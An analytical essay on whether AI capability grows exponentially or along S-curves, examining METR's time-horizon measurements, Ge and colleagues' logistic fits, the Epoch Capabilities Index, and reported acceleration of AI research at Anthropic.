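METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is the best-known evidence that AI capability grows exponentially. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues challenged that reading by fitting S-curves to METR's own measurements. In one of their fits, growth was already past its fastest point. Both sides published their equations, and METR has measured more models since, so readers can check the arguments and some of the forecasts.

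### From task attempts to a trend line

METR fits two curves in succession. The first describes a single AI model and involves no dates. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method by timing human experts on software and research tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI models. The task suite has since grown to about 230 tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR models its chance of success as

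p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR fits h and β separately for each model by maximum likelihood, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

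In March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On this curve, the model completes 98% of one-minute tasks, 81% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. But METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and so none long enough for the model to fail nearly always. The curve is therefore fitted to few data for the longest tasks.

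METR fits the second curve, the trend in the time horizon h, by regressing ln h on release date. The doubling time is ln(2) divided by the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Fits to more recent models give a doubling time of about four months.

The logistic curve in the first step relates a model's success rate to task length, not to time. Its ceiling is a success rate of 100%, which places no limit on h. If h grows exponentially, the curve can keep the same shape and move to the right by the same distance each year on a logarithmic scale. A good fit in the first step is therefore not evidence about whether progress will level off.

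METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve in the second step. METR has seen no slowdown in the growth of horizons, and when the data cover only the left side of a logistic curve, small changes in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes". The second reason reflects the ridge between ceiling and midpoint described earlier. It justifies ignoring any particular fitted ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. According to Ge and colleagues, an appendix to the original paper also reports that a sigmoid (S-curve) has its midpoint far in the future.

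### A midpoint in June 2025

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR labelled state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted one logistic curve to the horizons in minutes by least squares, and its midpoint was 6 June 2025. They concluded that it is at least plausible that capabilities will level off soon.

Their second model separates a base model's capability from the gain that comes from training it to reason:

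h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d))

The curves b and r are both logistic functions of the release date d, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. This time they put the formula into METR's first-step equation and fitted it to the results on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. The base curve had its midpoint on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The reasoning curve had its midpoint on 6 June 2026, which was still in the future.

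They interpret this as two successive technologies. Base models improved exponentially as companies used more data and larger networks, then slowed as scaling became too expensive, while reasoning kept overall performance growing. On this view, progress will plateau unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

To compare the models, Ge and colleagues computed each one's mean squared error in minutes. The square root, in the last column, is easier to interpret:

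| Model | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sigmoid | Squared errors in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | Likelihood of task results | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Squared errors in logarithms | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | Likelihood of task results | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
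| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Likelihood of task results | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The errors in the table cannot be used to rank the shapes, because only the first row comes from a fit that minimized the reported error. A more flexible model can do worse than its own special case only if the fit minimized something else, and the other rows include two such results. The model with two exponentials reduces to a single exponential when γ2 is close to zero, so some choice of its parameters would match METR's error of 340, but its reported error is more than eight times as large. The model with two sigmoids can closely approximate any single sigmoid, but its error is seven times that of the best single sigmoid.

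Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fits optimize different things, and they note that their models have more parameters, that they tested nothing on held-out data, and that the multiplicative assumption needs much more work. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning keeps that aim but has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which the fits do not support.

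### How a few recent models set the midpoint

Any fit to levels gives the largest values the most weight, and here those values belong to models released within about a year of each other. METR's horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 162 minutes, so a 10% error there adds 262 to the sum of squared errors. GPT-2's horizon was between half a second and three seconds, so even a 100% error adds less than 0.003.

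The paper does not give the sigmoid's ceiling, but we can estimate it from the midpoint, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. The midpoint, 6 June 2025, falls between the releases of OpenAI's o3 in April and xAI's Grok 4 in July. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's horizons for these models as 92 and 110 minutes. A straight line between them passes through 103 minutes on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The published curve misses the data by only about five minutes on average, so its true ceiling is probably between three and four hours.

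If this curve also passes through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its growth rate is about 2.9 per year. Extended back to February 2019, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.0002 seconds, which is thousands of times too short. The error would be too small to see on a linear chart in minutes, but on METR's logarithmic chart the curve would run far below all the early models.

This also explains how METR and Ge and colleagues could get such different midpoints from the same equation. On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve only bends downward, while METR's points lie close to a straight line that has recently become steeper. A fit to logarithms therefore improves as the ceiling gets higher and the midpoint gets later. A fit to levels can give the early years little weight and match the last few models, whose time horizons in November 2025 appeared to be growing by a roughly constant number of minutes per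 month.

The same mismatch had already produced the opposite conclusion. After METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a forecaster fitted a hyperbolic curve,

h(t) = C / (tS − t)^q

which becomes infinite at the date tS. With q = 1, its mean squared error was a third of the exponential's. But the forecaster had fitted the hyperbola to levels and the exponential to logarithms, then compared the errors in levels. When a reader refitted the exponential to levels too, its total error was 0.107, against 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The infinite horizons were due in November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3, and all three dates have passed. METR's own hyperbolic fit, to models released up to March 2025, was much worse than its exponential one.

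So the same lopsided scoring of the same series seemed to favor both a curve that flattens within months and one that explodes within months. Anyone comparing an exponential with a rival curve should fit both to levels or both to logarithms, and preferably run the comparison each way.

### A theorem that rules out acceleration

Ge and colleagues support their forecast with their theorem about products of logistic curves, in which growth slows at every midpoint. For n curves, the product is

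f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − nα)

Here x is time, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and the spacing α is at least 2. The proof splits the factors by whether their midpoints have passed. Factors past their midpoints are close to 1 and together reduce the product by at most a factor of four. Each remaining factor is close to exp(x − iα), and the combined error from this approximation is at most a factor of five. Multiplying the two groups shows that f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²) between the first midpoint and the last. Its growth rate there (the slope of log f) is about n − x/α, so it falls by 1 with each midpoint passed.

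The slowdown happens even if the logistic curves have different rates and uneven spacing. Each factor's growth rate, k(1 − Q/L), falls throughout, so the product's growth rate, which is their sum, falls too. This means the product is log-concave. Its doubling time is ln(2) divided by its growth rate, so the doubling time of a product of rising logistic curves can never get shorter.

The doubling time in METR's series seems to have shortened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons in October 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, which means a doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7.6. If the acceleration is real, neither a single logistic curve nor the product in the theorem can describe the whole series.

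The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can describe it, because its second factor is 1 + γ2r, not r, and adds almost no growth at first. If r is a logistic curve with growth rate k and midpoint t2, the slope of ln(1 + γ2r) works out as

k[σ(k(t − t2) + ln(1 + γ2)) − σ(k(t − t2))]

This is the difference between two logistic curves, one of which rises ln(1 + γ2)/k years before the other. It climbs from zero to a peak and returns to zero. The peak comes ln(1 + γ2)/(2k) years before the midpoint of r.

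Suppose the base curve has a growth rate of 1.2 and its midpoint in year 5, and the reasoning curve has a growth rate of 2 and its midpoint in year 7. With γ2 = 20, the doubling times in months are:

| Year | Pure product | With the added 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 31 | 32 |

In the pure product, the doubling time lengthens from the start. With the added 1, it lengthens slightly as the base curve slows, shortens while reasoning takes over, and then lengthens permanently. This second pattern is much closer to what METR observed up to 2025.

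The theorem and the fit therefore concern different models. The fitted model can reproduce the past trend, but the theorem doesn't determine how long its fast phase should last. That depends on when r passes its midpoint. Ge and colleagues estimated this date from about a year of data on reasoning models, when they estimated r was still below half its ceiling. They report no uncertainty interval for the date.

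### What later models did to the ceiling

Here are METR's estimates for the models around and after the June 2025 midpoint, next to the logistic curve reconstructed above, with its ceiling of 3.4 hours:

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | 95% interval | Reconstructed sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1h 32m | | 1h 23m |
| Grok 4 | 1h 50m | | 1h 56m |
| GPT-5 | 2h 17m | | 2h 8m |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2h 42m | | 2h 42m |
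| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4h 49m | 1h 49m to 20h 25m | 2h 43m |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11h 59m | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3h 0m |

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in the fit. METR published Opus 4.5's horizon on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, so the sigmoid was already below a published estimate when the preprint appeared. Opus 4.5 alone did not refute the sigmoid, because the interval for its horizon extends well below 3.4 hours. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR that it is unclear whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

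Even the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is above the implied ceiling. METR's estimates also rose far faster than the reconstructed curve allows, by 557 minutes in less than three months between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.6. The curve never adds more than about 12 minutes a month.

The exponential forecasts were also too low. With a seven-month doubling time, extrapolating from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about 3.5 hours at Opus 4.6's release, and a four-month doubling time gives 4.2. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 with a four-month doubling time gives about 7 hours, which is inside the interval. Cotra (2026) predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. One unusually strong model is strong evidence against a ceiling of 3.4 hours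 but only weak evidence for a faster exponential.

METR changed its task suite in January 2026, between its estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the two estimates come from slightly different measures. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had estimated before on the new suite, and the results mostly fell inside the old intervals, so the change is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

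The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also sensitive to the analysis. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its first-step fit, a penalty term that had made the success curves too shallow, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. It then tested other choices:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected model | 11h 59m |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9h |
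| Correction for noise in the human times | 7h 38m |
| Private tasks only | 7h 11m |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise, with success capped at 99.5% | 5h 9m |

In the second row, improving the model's results oddly shortens its horizon. This is because a few failures on easy tasks make the logistic curve shallow, and a shallow curve crosses 50% further to the right. The drop for private tasks comes almost entirely from five public research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

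All these estimates are above 3.4 hours, so the single sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025 is wrong as a forecast of METR's measure, even on the analysis least favorable to Opus 4.6.

The two-part model is harder to reject. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Doubling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon every seven months gives roughly 5 hours in June 2026, the midpoint of the reasoning curve. If the base curve had nearly levelled off by then, the final time horizon could be at most about twice as long, or 10 hours. The February estimate for Opus 4.6 was higher, but its interval includes 10 hours.

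Newer estimates could have settled the question if the task suite had kept up with the models. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, at least on tasks whose results can be checked automatically. This contradicts the plateau that the two-part model predicted for the second half of 2026, although a model with a later midpoint for reasoning would fit.

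### Four trajectories that fit equally well

Fitting the two steps separately treats each horizon as exact when it enters the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* instead fits everything at once, with a Bayesian version of a model used to score exams. Each AI model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of human time, but tasks of the same length can differ. Ability then follows one of four curves over time:

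- **Linear:** ability rises steadily, so the horizon grows exponentially.
- **Quadratic:** ability speeds up, so the doubling time shrinks.
- **Power law:** ability can speed up or slow down.
- **Saturating:** ability itself follows an S-curve.

On METR's 2026 suite, the four fit about equally well. A standard measure of how well each predicts left-out data differed by at most about six points, and they were almost equally well calibrated. Their forecasts are very different. These are the average dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one working month and 125 working years, with 95% intervals:

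| Trajectory | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval assumes that its own trajectory is correct. The linear row alone suggests that the one-month date is known to within about seven months either way, but under an equally good model the horizon will probably never reach one month. Ge and colleagues were right that METR's data do not rule out saturation. The same result undermines their midpoint, because if we cannot tell from the data whether ability is saturating, we can hardly use them to date when saturation began.

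The saturating model uses an S-curve for ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. The horizon can therefore double several more times while growth in ability is slowing, so the model can fit the jump to Opus 4.6 more easily than a logistic curve in minutes can.

A fifth trajectory, in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, produced almost the same distribution for that date as the prior, so the data contained essentially no information about the date. The power law narrowed the possibilities slightly, because its estimates did not support growth slower than exponential.

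METR staff objected in the comments that data going back to 2019 would favor a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Refitting to all the models did not change the overall picture much, but it revealed a kink around the start of the newer series, in 2024, that no single smooth curve fit well. Forecasters have to either explain the kink or drop the early years, which leaves only about two years of data to judge the curve's shape from.

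### How human time converts into difficulty

Part of the kink could come from the horizontal axis of the first step, the logarithm of human time. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly along this axis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption by fitting a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty was almost constant for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

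Even if AI ability had improved at a steady pace, horizons would have risen quickly while models crossed this flat stretch and more slowly afterward. The leading models crossed most of it between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration may be due more to the tasks than to AI progress. Someone fitting a curve in 2025 could also have mistaken the end of the flat stretch for the start of a plateau. The flat stretch cannot explain the rapid growth in 2026, because horizons were already measured in hours by then.

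The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that a single expert's time is within a factor of about three of the true length in 80% of cases, and that a researcher's guess is within a factor of four. Guesses are common among the longest tasks, where they matter most, because people have completed only about 5 of the 30 longest under timed conditions.

Uncertainty in human times affects the trend much less than it affects the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the line on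 a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time or create a bend. For example, METR may have had stronger experts on its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data. The longest tasks have the fewest timed attempts and determine the horizons of the newest models, so an error there would affect the part of the series needed to tell whether growth is slowing.

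The 80% horizon is even more uncertain. The Bayesian re-analysis distinguishes the success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length from the average success rate on all tasks of that length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first definition gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes and the second gives 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was about 15 minutes. The second definition is the useful one for someone giving a model a random task. But a METR statistician using a similar model and the same definition got 80% horizons about twice METR's, probably because he treated guessed task lengths separately. Published 80% horizons can therefore differ by more than a factor of ten for reasons unrelated to AI progress.

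### Shorter horizons on real work

Even an accurate trend in METR's measure might not describe ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR's note on the measure's limitations reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. On a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success.

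Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside AI companies contradict the exponential charts. He compares 80% horizons on real research work at OpenAI and Google with a benchmark figure of 26.7 hours for September 2026. His central estimates are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the benchmark figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second.

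The internal data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the company's own research, and from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research but reported that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

The ratio of 133 overstates the difference between benchmarks and real work, for three reasons. First, Naam took the 26.7 hours from a conversion of Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR's units, not from a METR measurement. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 70 minutes. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the 80% horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks. Progress may have been that fast, but the conversion could also overestimate horizons this long, where METR has little data.

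Second, the 26.7-hour figure is for the best model on the index, which may not be one that OpenAI's or Google's researchers were using. When Naam compares each company's internal horizon with the converted score of the same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are still large and are better evidence for his argument.

Third, the choice of an 80% success threshold matters a great deal, because 50% and 80% horizons can both be accurate yet give very different impressions of the same agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If those agents also have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, METR's logistic formula gives a β of about 0.6, the same as for Opus 4.6, and a 50% horizon of about two hours.

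Tasks that nobody could complete also limit time horizons measured at high success rates. If a fifth of delegated research tasks fail because the idea was wrong or the instructions were incomplete, no agent can have an 80% horizon of any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. METR warns of the same problem in its own data: if 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

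Other evidence supports Naam's general point that benchmark results overstate performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the capabilities index. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

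Whether the gap is changing matters more than its size when choosing between an exponential and an S-curve. Assuming a doubling time of 4.3 months, if the horizon for real work were always 33 times shorter than for METR's tasks, it would follow the same exponential about 22 months later, or about 30 months later if it were always 133 times shorter. Naam says that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend. That would imply either a longer doubling time for real work or a curve that is already bending. Four months of data from one company cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, especially as researchers may delegate harder tasks when their agents improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

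## Whether a second curve can predict the next AI paradigm

A forecaster can use an extra S-curve to describe a paradigm change that has happened, detect one that is under way, or forecast one that has not begun. Success at one is little evidence of success at the others. Ge and colleagues' base-and-reasoning model and Jin and colleagues' three waves both describe the past fairly well, but neither paper estimates when the next breakthrough will come.

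### Why the series cannot date a wave that has not begun

Let B(t) be the sum of the waves already visible, and F(t) the contribution of a future wave with ceiling L, growth rate k and starting date a. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s, the log-likelihood of the data Y is

constant − Σ[Y(t) − B(t) − F(t)]² / (2s²)

If the new wave starts after the last observation, F is zero at every date in the sum. The likelihood then doesn't depend on L, k or a, so it is the same for every possible future wave. A Bayesian forecast for the new wave is therefore the prior, minus any waves that should already have appeared.

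The early tail of a logistic curve hardly helps to predict a future wave. The curve has no starting date, so the wave already adds something to the observed data, but the amount can be tiny. A wave with a ceiling of 1,000 users, a growth rate of 0.5 per year and a midpoint 20 years after the data end adds 0.045 users in the last observed year. If the typical error is 10 users, including this wave in the model changes the likelihood by about half a percent, up or down depending on the noise.

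Years without a new wave rule out some early start dates, but how much longer a forecaster should then expect to wait depends on their prior. Suppose two forecasters both expect a new wave in ten years on average. One thinks it has a constant 10% chance per year of starting, and the other thinks it is equally likely to start at any time in the next 20 years. If ten years pass without a wave and both update correctly, the first will still expect to wait ten more years, while the second will expect to wait five.

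A forecaster can make a series of S-curves informative by linking them, for example by assuming that a new curve starts when the current one reaches 80% of its ceiling. The forecast then depends on the estimated ceiling, which is poorly determined before the curve's midpoint. It also depends on the 80% rule, which can be tested on only two or three past transitions in AI.

The rise of deep learning shows how an aggregate series can miss a new paradigm. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 47 titles from 2011 that contain "deep learning", and 10,368 from 2020. A curve fitted in 2011 to the total number of computer science papers could not have singled out those 47, though someone who read them might have noticed signs of a new paradigm.

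### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Detecting a paradigm change requires a measure that covers the years before and after it. Most benchmarks are too short-lived, because models go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins many benchmarks into one scale. They model the score of AI model m on benchmark b as

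score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. As in METR's success curve, the horizontal axis is not time, so the ceiling of 100% places no limit on C.

Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has difficulty 2, and both have α = 2. A model with capability 1 scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. A model with capability 2 scores 98% and 50%. Once enough models have taken both benchmarks, a new model's score on either one is enough to place it on the scale, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmark in common.

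Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by least squares. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying every C and D by a constant and dividing every α by it. To choose one of these equivalent solutions, they set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1. The fit uses neither release dates nor computing power, so it does not force capability to rise steadily over time.

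The best available models improved fairly steadily, gaining 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the rescaled public index, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, this is roughly 13 points a year. For models that METR had also tested, capability tracked the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, and 0.55 units corresponded to a horizon about 7.6 times as long. Linear growth on the index therefore means roughly exponential growth in time horizons.

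*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that the distances between scores on a capability index come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, and that developers and benchmark makers respond to each other. If researchers write harder tests whenever models master the old ones, the index may partly measure how quickly researchers write tests.

### When the data could show the arrival of reasoning models

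When Ho and colleagues allowed one change of slope, the best fit placed it in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Epoch AI describes the same change as a rise from about 8 to about 15 points a year and warns that scores before 2023 are very uncertain.

The bend is hard to attribute to reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, five months after it. A jump in level could explain the early date. Suppose progress follows one line until the new models arrive, then jumps by J points and continues at a faster rate. A fit that requires the two lines to meet will place the bend where they cross, which is J/(r2 − r1) years before the jump, where r1 and r2 are the old and new rates.

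Epoch AI publishes separate trends of about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Fitting a line to each group's record-setting scores puts the reasoning line 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line on 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out. The lines cross 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. So a change in September can easily produce an estimated break in the spring.

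However, reasoning may not explain the whole change. The best score among non-reasoning models rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then 11 points over the following year. The flat year may be noise, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130. If the flat year is real, progress in non-reasoning models also sped up in 2024.

The same scores give a rough idea of how soon a forecaster could have noticed:

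| Date | Latest record-setting reasoning model | What the scores show |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini, 136.6 | About 4 points above the old line, with a 90% interval that almost reaches it |
| December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | About 8 points above the old line, well outside the interval |
| April 2025 | o3, 147.1 | New rate between 3 and 28 points a year |
| June 2025 | o3-pro, 147.5 | New rate between 8 and 21 points a year |

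The higher level was clear after three months, but the 95% interval for the new rate did not exclude 6 points a year until after nine. These estimates are optimistic because they involve assuming the old rate is known and using today's scores, which draw on benchmark results that nobody had at the time.

Ho and colleagues tested detection more formally by simulating a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. With moderate noise, and with every developer speeding up at once, their method detected the change within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If such a speed-up has a 10% chance of occurring in a given period and the method never misses one, then at the 38% false alarm rate an alarm raises the probability to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to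 flag possible changes for further investigation.

A speed-up counted as detected only if the rate at least doubled. The historical speed-up was a factor of 1.95, so by that rule the method did not detect the arrival of reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by fitting each to early data and scoring its predictions on later data. The main test used predictions six months ahead. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on three of four measures (the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons and a mathematics index). Several other accelerating curves did almost as well. A single straight line did best on the fourth measure, where models have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

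This is good evidence that progress sped up in mathematics and programming. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because developers were also using more computing power to run models and doing more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It is not evidence for a second S-curve, because none of the eight curves has a ceiling. Fitting the winning pair of lines also required labeling the reasoning models, which nobody could have done before they existed.

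### Whether faster progress at Anthropic is a new curve

In November 2026 METR reported a further acceleration at Anthropic, after its staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

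According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version adds hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, with few links to the public ones, so the two indexes are not interchangeable. But the public scores show a similar change. Anthropic's top score rose about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then about 24 a year until November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Extending the line for reasoning models through mid-2026 would have predicted about 168. These rates use only the first and last scores of each period, so they are rougher than METR's.

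A one-off jump is the simplest alternative to a faster rate. Anthropic's Mythos models, introduced in April 2026, scored well above their predecessors, perhaps because they were larger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump followed by the old rate, but points out that the unreleased models in METR's data do not. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the graph and found that a jump and a rate 1.63 times the old one together fit quite well. The jump therefore explains part of the estimated acceleration, but probably not all of it.

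There is also disagreement about the cause. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the extra 0.9 is split in that proportion, everything else would have raised the rate to only about 1.2 times its old level. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

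nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, proposed a different cause after METR's report came out. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so each company sped up once. Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later. On that view, the recent change belongs to the same wave as the earlier one.

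The public scores count somewhat against this. Before the change, Anthropic's scores rose 13 points a year, about as fast as those of the record-setting reasoning models and roughly twice as fast as those of non-reasoning models. If Anthropic had not yet benefited from the reasoning wave, its earlier rate should have been lower. But it released its first reasoning model in February 2025, so it may have benefited in two stages.

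Others expect the acceleration to fade. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, suggests that companies are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low base, which gives fast but temporary gains. *METR Time Horizons* gives a similar interpretation of METR's 80% horizons: stagnation after GPT-4, then a burst of progress from reinforcement learning, then a return to the earlier slope after o3.

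One year of faster progress is consistent with all three explanations, but they imply different future rates. If Anthropic joined the shift to reasoning models late, its rate of progress should stay near the new level for a while. If it is scaling up from a low base, the rate should fall back. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the rate could keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

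For now, a steeper trend describes the data better than a new S-curve. The scores have no bend from which to estimate a ceiling, and AI assistance is not obviously a new paradigm, since it can speed up work on existing methods. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes progress that speeds up because more research gets done from progress that speeds up because each improvement is easier to find. A new paradigm mainly makes improvements easier to find. The index records only the combined result of more research and easier improvements, so no curve fitted to it can separate the two.

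### Forecasting from the gaps between past waves

When the series gives no information about the next wave, a forecaster can use the rate at which past waves arrived. The simplest assumption is that waves arrive at random at a constant average rate. In Jin and colleagues' fit, the midpoints are 1957, 1993 and 2024, so two new waves arrived in the 67 years after the first. The best estimate of the mean wait is 67/2, or about 34 years.

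With two arrivals in 67 years, the 95% range for the mean wait is 9 to 277 years. If the expected number of arrivals in that time were 7.22, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer, and if it were 0.242, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more. Dividing 67 years by each expected number gives the two ends of the range.

The range also depends on which waves the forecaster counts:

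| New waves counted | Best estimate of the mean wait | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One (leaving out the poorly timed second wave) | 67 years | 12 to 2,646 years |
| Two | 34 years | 9 to 277 years |
| Three (adding reasoning models) | 22 years | 8 to 108 years |

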